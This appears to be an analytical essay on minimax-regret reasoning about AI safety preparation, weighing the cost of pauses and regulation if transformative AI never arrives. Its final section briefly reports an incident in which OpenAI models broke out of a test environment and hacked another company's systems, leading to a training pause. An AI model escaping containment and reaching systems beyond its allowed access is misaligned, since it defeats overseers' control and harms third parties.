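# No-transformative-AI scenarios and the regret cost of heavy AI safety preparation

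## What minimax regret asks, and what counts as transformative AI

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can put agreed probabilities on the future. For each option, a planner works out how far it could fall short of whatever would have been best in hindsight, then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. Planners have used the rule for power supply, flood defences and climate policy. It is also relevant to AI policy. A government or charitable funder may have advisers who disagree about whether transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive within ten years, within fifty, or not at all. It then has to decide whether to prepare heavily anyway, and to work out what it would lose if the technology never came.

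*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, describes two mistakes a government can make. It can act too early, on poor information, and stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, or it can act too late, when it has lost the chance to govern the technology. A common reply is that the second mistake is so much worse that planners should assume transformative AI is coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, presents this argument and an objection to it. Taken far enough, the argument justifies almost any amount of precautionary spending, because anyone can defend one more safety programme by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Minimax regret could limit that spending because it measures the waste from unneeded preparation and the damage from failing to prepare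 on the same scale. Whether it does depends on which futures the planner includes.

### Loss and regret

A scenario is one way the world might turn out, in the respects the planner cannot control. An option is something the planner can do. Loss is how bad things are when a given option meets a given scenario, in whatever unit the planner likes: dollars, lives, a share of world output. Regret then follows by subtraction:

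regret of x in scenario i = loss of x in i − the smallest loss any option has in i

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, write the regret of option x in scenario i as R_i(x) = C_i(x) − min C_i(z), where C is cost and z runs over all options. The best option in a scenario has zero regret there. The minimax-regret choice is the option whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

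Suppose there are two options, preparing heavily and carrying on lightly, and two scenarios. In the dangerous-TAI scenario, transformative AI (TAI) arrives and causes a catastrophe unless there has been heavy preparation. In the no-TAI scenario, TAI does not arrive before 2100, whatever policy anyone chooses. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that heavy preparation costs 10 units in either scenario and that the catastrophe causes a loss of 100. Heavy preparation has no regret in the dangerous-TAI scenario and a regret of 10 in the no-TAI scenario, where the spending achieves nothing. Carrying on lightly has no regret in the no-TAI scenario and a regret of 90 in the dangerous-TAI scenario, because it loses 100 when heavy preparation would have lost only 10. The worst regret is 10 for heavy preparation and 90 for carrying on lightly, so heavy preparation is the minimax-regret choice. An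 option's regret in the no-TAI scenario is its regret price, which is 10 for heavy preparation.

If preparation instead costs 60, its worst regret rises to 60 and the worst regret of carrying on lightly drops to 40, so the rule now favours carrying on lightly. In this simple set-up, the choice changes when preparation costs half as much as the catastrophe it prevents. Someone who gave each scenario a probability of one half would change their mind at the same point. So the rule is less free of probabilities than it looks, at least with two options and two scenarios. A planner who thinks the no-TAI scenario has a one-in-twenty chance but follows the rule acts as though the chance were one in two.

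### Expected value and minimax loss

The usual alternative is expected value, which means choosing the option with the smallest total loss after weighting the loss in each scenario by its probability. With losses of 10 for preparation and 100 for catastrophe, expected value favours preparing whenever the dangerous scenario has a probability above 10 percent. This works well for anyone who has a probability, but agreeing on one is difficult. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. In this example, advisers who put the probability at 9 percent and 11 percent would give the government opposite advice.

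A planner can also ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst loss is smallest. This rule is called minimax loss, or maximin when economists count welfare instead of loss. An article in Lawfare recommends it for AI regulation, arguing that AI carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and that its costs and benefits are hard to quantify in advance. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes the rule as tempting when people can list the bad outcomes but cannot say how likely they are, and names AI as a possible case.

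Under minimax loss, a single scenario in which every option does badly can settle the whole decision. Suppose the loss from preparing heavily is 10 units again, and we add a hopeless scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe of 1,000 units whether or not we prepare. Light preparation loses 1,000 there and heavy preparation loses 1,010. Minimax loss now favours light preparation, which saves 10 units in the hopeless scenario but gives up the 90 that heavy preparation would have saved in the dangerous one. In the hopeless scenario, heavy preparation has a regret of 10 and light preparation has none, so the worst regrets are still 10 for heavy preparation and 90 for light.

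Anderson and Zachary treat this as one of the main attractions of regret, and they give a small test of it. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios, used each rule to choose an option, and averaged the costs of the chosen options. Minimax loss averaged 0.3429 and minimax regret 0.3286. Choosing by expected cost, the best possible rule in that set-up, gives 0.325. The test favors minimax regret because the two scenarios were equally likely.

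Planners have other reasons for liking the rule. A public body whose decision will enrich some firms and hurt others can follow a fixed procedure instead of defending a contested probability, which protects it from charges of favouritism. Planners also need fewer estimates, because any cost that is the same under every option in a given scenario cancels when regret is calculated. An electricity planner doesn't need to know what a national hydrogen network would cost if that cost is the same under every generating plan, and an AI planner doesn't need to estimate the damage that no amount of preparation would avert.

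### Savage's proposal and Manski's defence

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the worst-case rule in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951, objected to the pessimism of looking only at the worst states, and proposed regret as another way to find an option that does tolerably well in all states. Dominitz and Manski (2025) tell this history in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* and state the criterion in terms of welfare. Minimax regret selects the action c that minimises the maximum over states s of [max w(d, s) − w(c, s)], where w is welfare and d runs over every available action. This is the loss formula with the sign reversed. They call an action's maximum regret its maximum distance from optimality.

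The economist Charles Manski is the rule's most persistent modern advocate. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he supports it by criticizing how statisticians test medical treatments. By convention, they hold the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment to 5 percent but accept a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. The theory gives no reason for guarding so much more strongly against the first mistake, and the convention ignores how much harm each mistake does. Regret multiplies the chance of an error by the size of the resulting loss, and treats both kinds of error alike. Applied to AI, this means that neither side starts with the burden of proof. Preparing for a technology that never comes and failing to prepare for one that does are both errors, and each is weighed by the loss it causes.

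Manski also points out that when a planner can split a population between two treatments, minimax regret generally hedges by assigning some people to each, while maximin gives everyone the same one. In the example above, preparation at nine tenths of full scale would leave a regret of 9 in both scenarios, slightly better than the 10 from full preparation. This assumes that nine tenths of the effort averts nine tenths of the catastrophe, which may well be false for a safety programme.

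Climate policy has been the main testing ground for minimax regret. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applied the rule to uncertainty about both the correct climate model and the discount rate (how steeply to mark down costs that fall on later generations). The analysis pointed to a fairly low discount rate of 2 percent a year. Choosing that rate is partly a moral question, so the rule can handle disputes about values as well as facts. More recently, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used the rule to choose an emissions policy across rival model structures.

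Theorists have recognised since Savage's paper that, under this rule, adding an option that nobody picks can change the choice among the others. If the new option is the best one in some scenario, it raises the regret of every other option in that scenario.

### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the ones brought by farming or industrialisation. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, the post also gives a more detailed definition, though neither strictly implies the other. AI could meet the detailed definition in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives such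 a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages. Or it could drive such a transition itself, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Even so, the idea's boundaries are vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions then in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. People who use the term in Karnofsky's sense do agree that it implies a very large change. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* was written mainly to stress that this change would be much larger than what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

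Rival definitions are based on capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work, or most intellectual tasks, as well as a person can. Superintelligence means one that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be broader than either, so a system brilliant at one important science and poor at everything else might qualify. Other analysts want a measurable definition. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often translate transformative AI into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which would raise world growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. Growth alone probably misses part of what people care about. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists income distribution, decision-making power and human well-being alongside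 growth as big questions for economists.

Forecasts vary greatly with the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts have moved earlier since, but that 69-year gap comes largely from wording, so a claim that transformative AI will or will not arrive this century is unclear unless it specifies a definition.

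Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, it is widely deployed, and society measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, though software spreads faster. Because transformative AI is defined by its impact, the no-TAI scenario concerns only the last stage. AI in that scenario could be better than human experts in many fields while the economy kept growing at roughly its old rate. It could also be dangerous, since systems well short of general intelligence might help people attack computer networks or misuse biology. Some preparation would therefore be worthwhile even if transformative AI never came. What it recovers is its salvage value, and leaving that out would overstate the regret from preparing.

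### Preparation, and the scenario that charges for it

Heavy preparation can mean a long pause, very large safety spending, strict regulation, or a mix of these. A pause halts or delays the training of more capable systems. Safety spending pays for research on controlling AI and for testing and monitoring models. Strict regulation limits what developers may build or release, for instance by requiring a licence first. If no transformative AI arrives, each kind wastes something different. A pause gives up several years of ordinary AI progress, spending uses up money and skilled people's time, and regulation deters projects that can't be counted afterwards because they were never started.

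If a planner lists only scenarios in which maximum preparation is the best available option, that option has zero regret in all of them, and minimax regret selects it however much it costs. Without the no-TAI scenario, heavy preparation wins in the two-by-two example whether it costs 10, 60 or 99. The rule counts wasted preparation only if the list includes a scenario in which preparation is wasted.

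Published arguments come close to this. Sarma and colleagues weigh the downsides of preparing too much against those of preparing too little, and the case for heavy preparation compares transformative AI in the early 2030s with transformative AI in 2050. If it arrives in 2050, the only apparent downside is that investment in testing, talent and monitoring came early, and those assets keep their value. That seems right for testing and talent, but much less so for a ten-year pause. They also describe the downsides of excessive precaution, but acknowledge that they do not develop a scenario of sustained stagnation in AI.

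A medical example in Dominitz and Manski (2026), *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, shows how much a missing scenario can matter. A doctor must either watch a patient or treat aggressively, knowing only that the chance of illness lies somewhere in a range. The outcome scores 1 for a healthy patient left untreated, 0 for a sick patient left untreated and, say, 0.8 for anyone treated. Treatment is then right if the chance of illness is above 20 percent, and under minimax regret the doctor treats if the midpoint of the range is above 20 percent. If the range is 5 to 30 percent, the midpoint is 17.5 percent and the doctor watches. If the lowest probabilities are removed, so that the range is 15 to 30 percent, the midpoint rises to 22.5 percent and the doctor treats, even though the highest possible chance of illness is still 30 percent.

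The opposite complaint is that a far-fetched scenario counts as much as any other once it is on the list. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each scenario a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regrets by that number before looking for the maximum. In the version of the example where preparation costs 60, the worst regret is 60 for preparing and 40 for not preparing, so the rule rejects preparation. If the no-TAI scenario has a membership of one half, its 60 becomes 30, and the rule favors preparation. Unlike probabilities, memberships need not add up to one, so a planner can lower one scenario's membership without raising another's. Advisers who could not agree on a probability may not agree on a membership either. Dominitz and Manski regard the method's usefulness to real decision makers as the main open question and plan to study it empirically.

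Preparation can lead to regret not only in the no-TAI scenario but also in a benign-TAI scenario, where transformative AI arrives and goes well even without extra preparation. In the benign scenario, a pause delays benefits on the scale of an industrial revolution, and the regret from that delay could easily exceed any regret in a world where the technology never arrives. We need the full regret table to determine whether the no-TAI scenario changes the choice once a benign-TAI scenario is included.

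The no-TAI scenario is defined to hold "whatever policy anyone chooses", so it covers only futures in which transformative AI would have failed to arrive anyway. If a strict pause kept the technology from arriving before 2100, that outcome would belong under the dangerous or the benign scenario, as a result of the policy. The regret table requires the same assumption that Anderson and Zachary make, that the planner's decision does not alter the scenarios.

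## Defining the scenario in which no transformative AI arrives

Estimating what a pause would waste requires comparing two histories, one with the pause and one without. The phrase "no transformative AI before 2100" is too vague to specify either, because it covers both a world where AI stops improving next year and one where AI outperforms most scientists while the economy keeps growing at 2 or 3 percent. At least three more specific versions of the scenario lead to different cost estimates.

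In the stall version, capabilities level off before AI becomes transformative, and a pause does little harm. Suppose progress would have ended in 2030, but a government halts training from 2027 to 2037. Developers then need about three more years to reach the plateau, so from 2040 the world has the same AI it would have had without the pause. Until then, it goes without at most three years' worth of improvement. If progress has already ended when the pause begins, the world loses almost nothing.

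In the ordinary-growth version, AI capabilities keep rising, perhaps past human level in most fields, but the economy grows at roughly its historical rate. A ten-year pause would then leave AI up to ten years behind where it would otherwise have been, until developers catch up. The lost benefits may be modest compared with those of an industrial revolution, but they can accumulate for decades.

In the late version, the transformation still comes, but not until, say, 2110. Up to 2100, a pause causes the same losses as in the ordinary-growth version. It may also delay the transformation by ten years, and because the transformation is so large, the loss from that delay could outweigh all the earlier ones. A planner who counts losses only up to 2100 misses this. Counting later losses means deciding how much to discount those that fall on people not yet born. Early safety research has a better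 chance of proving useful in the late version than in the other two, although methods for controlling the systems of the 2020s may be useless for those of the 2110s.

### Is a stall still plausible?

Evidence from 2026 makes the stall version hard to maintain. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November.

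Lifland and several of his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. Both figures are far from a stall. They were grading their own group's predictions, but Todd (2026) also found evidence against a stall in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and mostly only the heads of AI companies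 were too optimistic, by a little.

Progress could still stop. Sarma and colleagues list conditions that could cause another "AI winter", including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power and tighter credit. They also cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good human-written public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is an open question whether synthetic data can fully replace it. But even if progress stalled tomorrow, AI would remain at its December 2026 level and adoption would continue for years, so a scenario in which AI stays weak is no longer possible.

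A stall would also have to last for 74 years. Many researchers doubt that current methods are enough, and Dominitz and Manski are sceptical of current architectures too, but these doubts concern one family of techniques. The more sceptical researchers in Sarma and colleagues' classification expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits, and they put human-level AI in the 2050s or later, after someone finds a new approach. A stall lasting until 2100 would require that nobody finds one.

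### Capable AI with ordinary growth

The ordinary-growth version is much better supported. Its best evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on it on average, much longer than most surveys take. But the team had invited 4,866 experts, so those who took part may not be typical. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent to correct for this, which lowered their growth forecasts somewhat.

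The survey covers AI capabilities and their economic effects separately. Respondents first estimated the probability of three levels of AI progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that would take five days, and autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents then forecast US growth, both overall and assuming each level of progress.

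On average the economists gave 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid. Superforecasters leaned further towards slow progress, with 45.0 percent on slow and 12.6 percent on rapid. The public gave 40.8, 41.0 and 18.1 percent. Given Todd's finding about who has underestimated AI lately, the superforecasters' and the public's weights on slow progress are probably too high. The growth forecasts, which matter more here, were these:

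| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Median annual growth forecast, 2045–2049 | Same, if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For the years up to 2030, the median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5 percent. That is ordinary growth, though above the usual official and private-sector baselines of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, a rate the United States last sustained over a decade in 1992–2001. The economists were very uncertain about this, with median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of 1.0 and 7.0 percent, and some of the AI experts expected growth well above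 10 percent.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary of the study, many economists pointed to earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to raise productivity. Others wrote that power plants and data centres take years to build, that human labour would remain a bottleneck in some sectors, or that ageing populations and trade wars would offset part of the gain. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

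Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. So faster progress in AI capabilities, even the acceleration of 2026, does not refute the ordinary-growth version. An economist who already expects 3.5 percent growth in a world with superhuman AI has little reason to change that forecast because superhuman AI looks closer.

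The survey is weaker support for a scenario that runs to 2100, because its horizon is 2050 and growth of 2.5 percent in the late 2040s is compatible with a takeoff in the 2060s. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that does reach 2100 and is much less favourable to the ordinary-growth version. In it, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by then if AI that can broadly substitute for human labour is developed. Even these two researchers, who take explosive growth seriously, leave about half the probability on something less in that case.

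Whether the survey's rapid-progress world counts as transformative also depends on the definition. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI that could do most of the world's jobs at roughly human cost would be transformative regardless of growth. The rapid-progress world would probably meet that definition in 2030 but would not meet a threshold of tenfold faster growth in 2050. In that world, the economists expect labour force participation to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent and the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of wealth by 2050. Both figures have precedents in American history, so it seems reasonable to classify such a world as no-TAI when transformation means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. But it is a borderline case, and the difference in growth compounds. At 3.5 percent a year, the US economy would be about thirteen times today's size by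 2100, compared with about six times at 2.5 percent.

### AI as normal technology

People who argue that AI will change the economy slowly often cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a normal technology like electricity and the internet, rather than as something like a separate species. Their thesis never depended on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it.

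In the latest version of this position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede even more about AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology. But they argue that the pace of social change depends on how fast people and organisations can adapt. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so a large increase in candidate drugs does not produce a similar increase in cures. They also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

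It is doubtful that this is a no-TAI scenario. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and adds that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. By the definition used here, that is transformative AI arriving slowly. If the change is complete by 2080, the planner should classify it as benign or dangerous TAI, depending on how it goes. It belongs under the late version only if it takes until after 2100. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey provide better evidence for the ordinary-growth version than its best-known advocates do.

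The slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe seems to reduce the harm from a pause in training new models. If organisations take decades to absorb what AI can already do, they would have a large backlog to work through during a pause, which would start to do harm only once adoption caught up with what existing models can do. A ban on using AI in new settings, by contrast, would do harm immediately.

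The best reply to the normal-technology view is that bottlenecks slowed earlier technologies but would slow this one less. Electricity could not reorganise a factory by itself, but an AI system might if it could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and work on its own deployment problems. Sarma and colleagues note that competition would put companies and countries under pressure to let it. Such a system may be close. Lifland and colleagues now think it likely that in 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human research team in the world and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions by other forecasters, as well as the views of many sceptics. Narayanan partly concedes the point, since he defends the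 framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity and names AI systems improving themselves as a possible one.

Researchers close to the work disagree about whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their product, so it is hard to know which group's view should get more weight.

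Bottlenecks are a stronger argument against transformative AI in the next ten years than in the next 74. Laws change and builders eventually finish power plants, so a delay of several decades would prove Narayanan and Kapoor completely right, but transformative AI could still arrive before 2100.

### What the timeline surveys add

The newest expert survey gives only limited support to the late version. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050. If the economy then took two to four decades to respond, as American factories did with electricity, the transformation would fall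 between 2070 and 2090. The late version therefore requires either that AGI arrive after 2050 or that the economy respond more slowly than factories did to electricity.

Other forecasts have moved earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though on a less demanding definition than most. Of the results here, only the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, gives a date beyond 2100. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same question had produced a median of 2164 a year earlier. Because the answer shifted by 48 years in one year, it is weak evidence for either an early or a late arrival.

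Forecasters have often put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. Sarma and colleagues caution that this pattern comes from a small dataset, but the panel's forecast of 2050, which was 24 years away, fits it. A median is also a poor guide to the chance that human-level AI won't arrive this century, because a group with a median of 2050 could still put a quarter of its probability after 2100.

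### The scenario must not depend on the policy

Regret compares all the options within one scenario, so the scenario has to be a fact about the world that holds whichever option the planner picks. "No transformative AI arrived because we paused" fails this test because it holds only if the planner picks the pause. Take the earlier example, where heavy preparation costs 10 and the catastrophe costs 100, and suppose the heavy preparation is a pause. The entry for the pause is 10. The entry for light preparation should be 100 if the technology was dangerous, because it would have arrived without the pause. With these entries, the row duplicates the dangerous-TAI scenario. If the planner instead enters zero for light preparation, on the grounds that no transformative AI arrives in this scenario, the pause is wrongly assigned a regret of 10 even though it worked.

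A scenario can still describe a different result for each of the planner's options. "Transformative AI arrives in 2040 without a pause and in 2050 with one" is a proper scenario, because the whole sentence is true or false regardless of what the planner does. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast usable by conditioning it on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Much of the other evidence is harder to separate from the policy choices being evaluated. Sarma and colleagues include regulation and public backlash among the possible causes of an AI winter, but a planner who is deciding on regulation has to exclude regulation as a cause and treat backlash with caution. Some of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave policy responses as a reason for expecting ordinary growth, so part of their 2.5 percent may reflect restrictions the planner is still considering. The clinical trials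 in the normal-technology argument take years partly because of rules that a government could change, some of which Kapoor and colleagues want reformed. The ordinary-growth version counts as a scenario only if growth stays ordinary even under the lightest regulation being considered.

Expectations cause a subtler version of the same problem. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, while pessimistic ones may drive them away. Their example is Moore's law, a forecast that became a target for a whole industry. A government that announced a long pause might scare off investors and so help cause a stall it had treated as independent of its own actions. Other countries' policies are easier to handle, because a government can treat another country's pause as an outside condition as long as that country would have paused anyway.

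These conditions make the ordinary-growth version specific enough for a cost estimate. Whatever policy the planner chooses, AI never lifts US growth much above 4 percent a year before 2100, and it does not transform society as much as the industrial revolution did in some other way, such as through surveillance or autonomous weapons. With light preparation, capabilities keep improving and growth runs at between 2.5 and 4 percent. A pause removes part of whatever AI was adding to growth. The 4 percent ceiling is a judgement based on the middle of the survey's rapid-progress forecasts, and a planner could defend a somewhat higher one.

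### Whether to keep an unlikely scenario

The scenario should be included because minimax regret covers every possible outcome, however unlikely, and nobody has shown this one to be impossible. Leaving it out implicitly gives it a probability of zero. Most of the economists who spent a working day on the question expect ordinary growth until at least 2050, and the record of AI forecasting gives little reason to overrule them with confidence. In an analysis of 95 past predictions, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions. Advocates of heavy preparation usually say that a government should plan for an AI catastrophe even if the chance is only a few percent. By the same standard, it should also plan for the possibility that the preparation turns out to be unnecessary.

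The argument for dropping it is that minimax regret gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as any other. If the list included every scenario that nobody can rule out, it would include some that few people would want to decide policy, such as one in which a pause lets a reckless developer take the lead and cause the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent. The choice would then depend mostly on which scenarios the list's author thought of. This is a good reason to drop the stall version, which has to fit the evidence of 2026 and hold through seven decades of further research. It is a weaker reason to drop the ordinary-growth version, which many economists would call their central forecast, at least up to 2050.

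## Estimating what a pause costs

The loss from a pause is the benefits it delays. To estimate it, a planner has to specify what stops, for how long, and which benefits depend on what stops. A government could stop developers from training new frontier models (the most capable ones), stop companies from putting AI to new uses, or stop all AI work. Most calls for a pause concern training. A training pause delays only the gains that need better models, because adoption of existing ones continues. A halt to new uses delays the gains from every use that has not yet spread. A halt to all AI work also takes away tools people already use, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT in 2023.

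### The delay formula

Suppose that in the ordinary-growth version of the no-TAI scenario, AI eventually raises yearly output by a share G. The gain builds up gradually, as models improve and firms learn to use them. A pause that sets the whole process back by T years makes every part of the gain arrive T years late, from the first tenth of a percent to the last. Each tenth of a percent costs a tenth of a percent of a year's output for every year it is late, so the total, measured in years of output, is

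cost of delay = G × T

If G is 1 percent and T is 5 years, the cost is 5 percent of one year's output, before discounting. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so its share of the cost would be about $1.5 trillion. Slow adoption delays the loss but doesn't change the total, because each part of the gain still arrives five years late, whether the gain takes ten years to build up or forty. The formula assumes that the gain eventually levels off and that the planner keeps counting losses until it has.

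A training pause costs less than this, because part of G comes from models that already exist. If they would deliver half of the gain on their own, the five-year pause costs 2.5 percent of a year's output. The delay may also be shorter than the ban, because work on chips and algorithms would probably continue while training stopped. If developers recovered three of the five lost years soon after the ban ended, the cost would fall from 5 percent towards 2. Discounting at 3 percent a year would also reduce the cost, from 5 percent to 3.4 if the whole gain would have arrived ten years from now.

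### How much ordinary AI adds

The best-known low estimate, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is close to the 1 percent in the example. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the savings on that work. He took about 20 percent of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. With average cost savings of about 14 percent on those tasks, productivity rises by 0.66 percent over the decade. The method is still useful, but the inputs describe the AI of 2023, and the share of tasks worth automating has surely grown since.

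Later estimates are higher. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) projected that AI would raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (Filippucci et al., 2025), written for the OECD, estimated that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025), by two researchers at Anthropic, gave a higher figure. It used 100,000 conversations to estimate how much time Claude saved on each kind of task, and concluded that the models of the time could add 1.8 points a year for a decade if the whole economy adopted them. That is probably too high for those models, because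 it leaves out the time people spend checking the work afterwards.

The 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues gives another high figure. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist forecasts growth in the late 2040s one percentage point higher than in their baseline forecast, which is a rough measure of what rapid progress would add.

| Estimate | Gain from AI | Cost of delaying all of it by five years |
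| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.66% of output | 3% of one year's output |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 3.7% of output | 19% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | 4% to 14% of output | 20% to 70% |
| Tamkin and McCrory, 2025 | 20% of output | 100% |
| Karger and colleagues, 2026 | 1 extra point of growth a year until 2050 | 100% |

The last two rows show the same cost, but a training pause would affect the two gains very differently. Tamkin and McCrory's gain comes entirely from existing models, so a ban on training new ones would not delay it, while a ban on deployment would delay nearly all of it. The survey's extra point of growth depends on AI getting much better, so a training pause would delay most of it.

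The final row also breaks the formula's assumption that the gain levels off. If growth stays at 2.5 percent for five years and only then rises to 3.5, the economy ends up nearly 5 percent smaller than it would have been and stays that way until developers catch up. By 2050 the accumulated loss is about one year's output. If the extra growth lasted until 2100, the loss would be a little over three years' output, roughly a hundred times the cost on Acemoglu's figures. The largest uncertainty about the cost of a pause in the no-TAI scenario is therefore whether AI raises output once or gives a lasting increase in growth. The Penn Wharton group expects the boost to growth to fade after the early 2030s, and the survey stops at 2050. A planner might reasonably use 20 percent of a year's output as a central estimate and one year's output as a high one.

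### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Developers have so far tried only short, partial pauses. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

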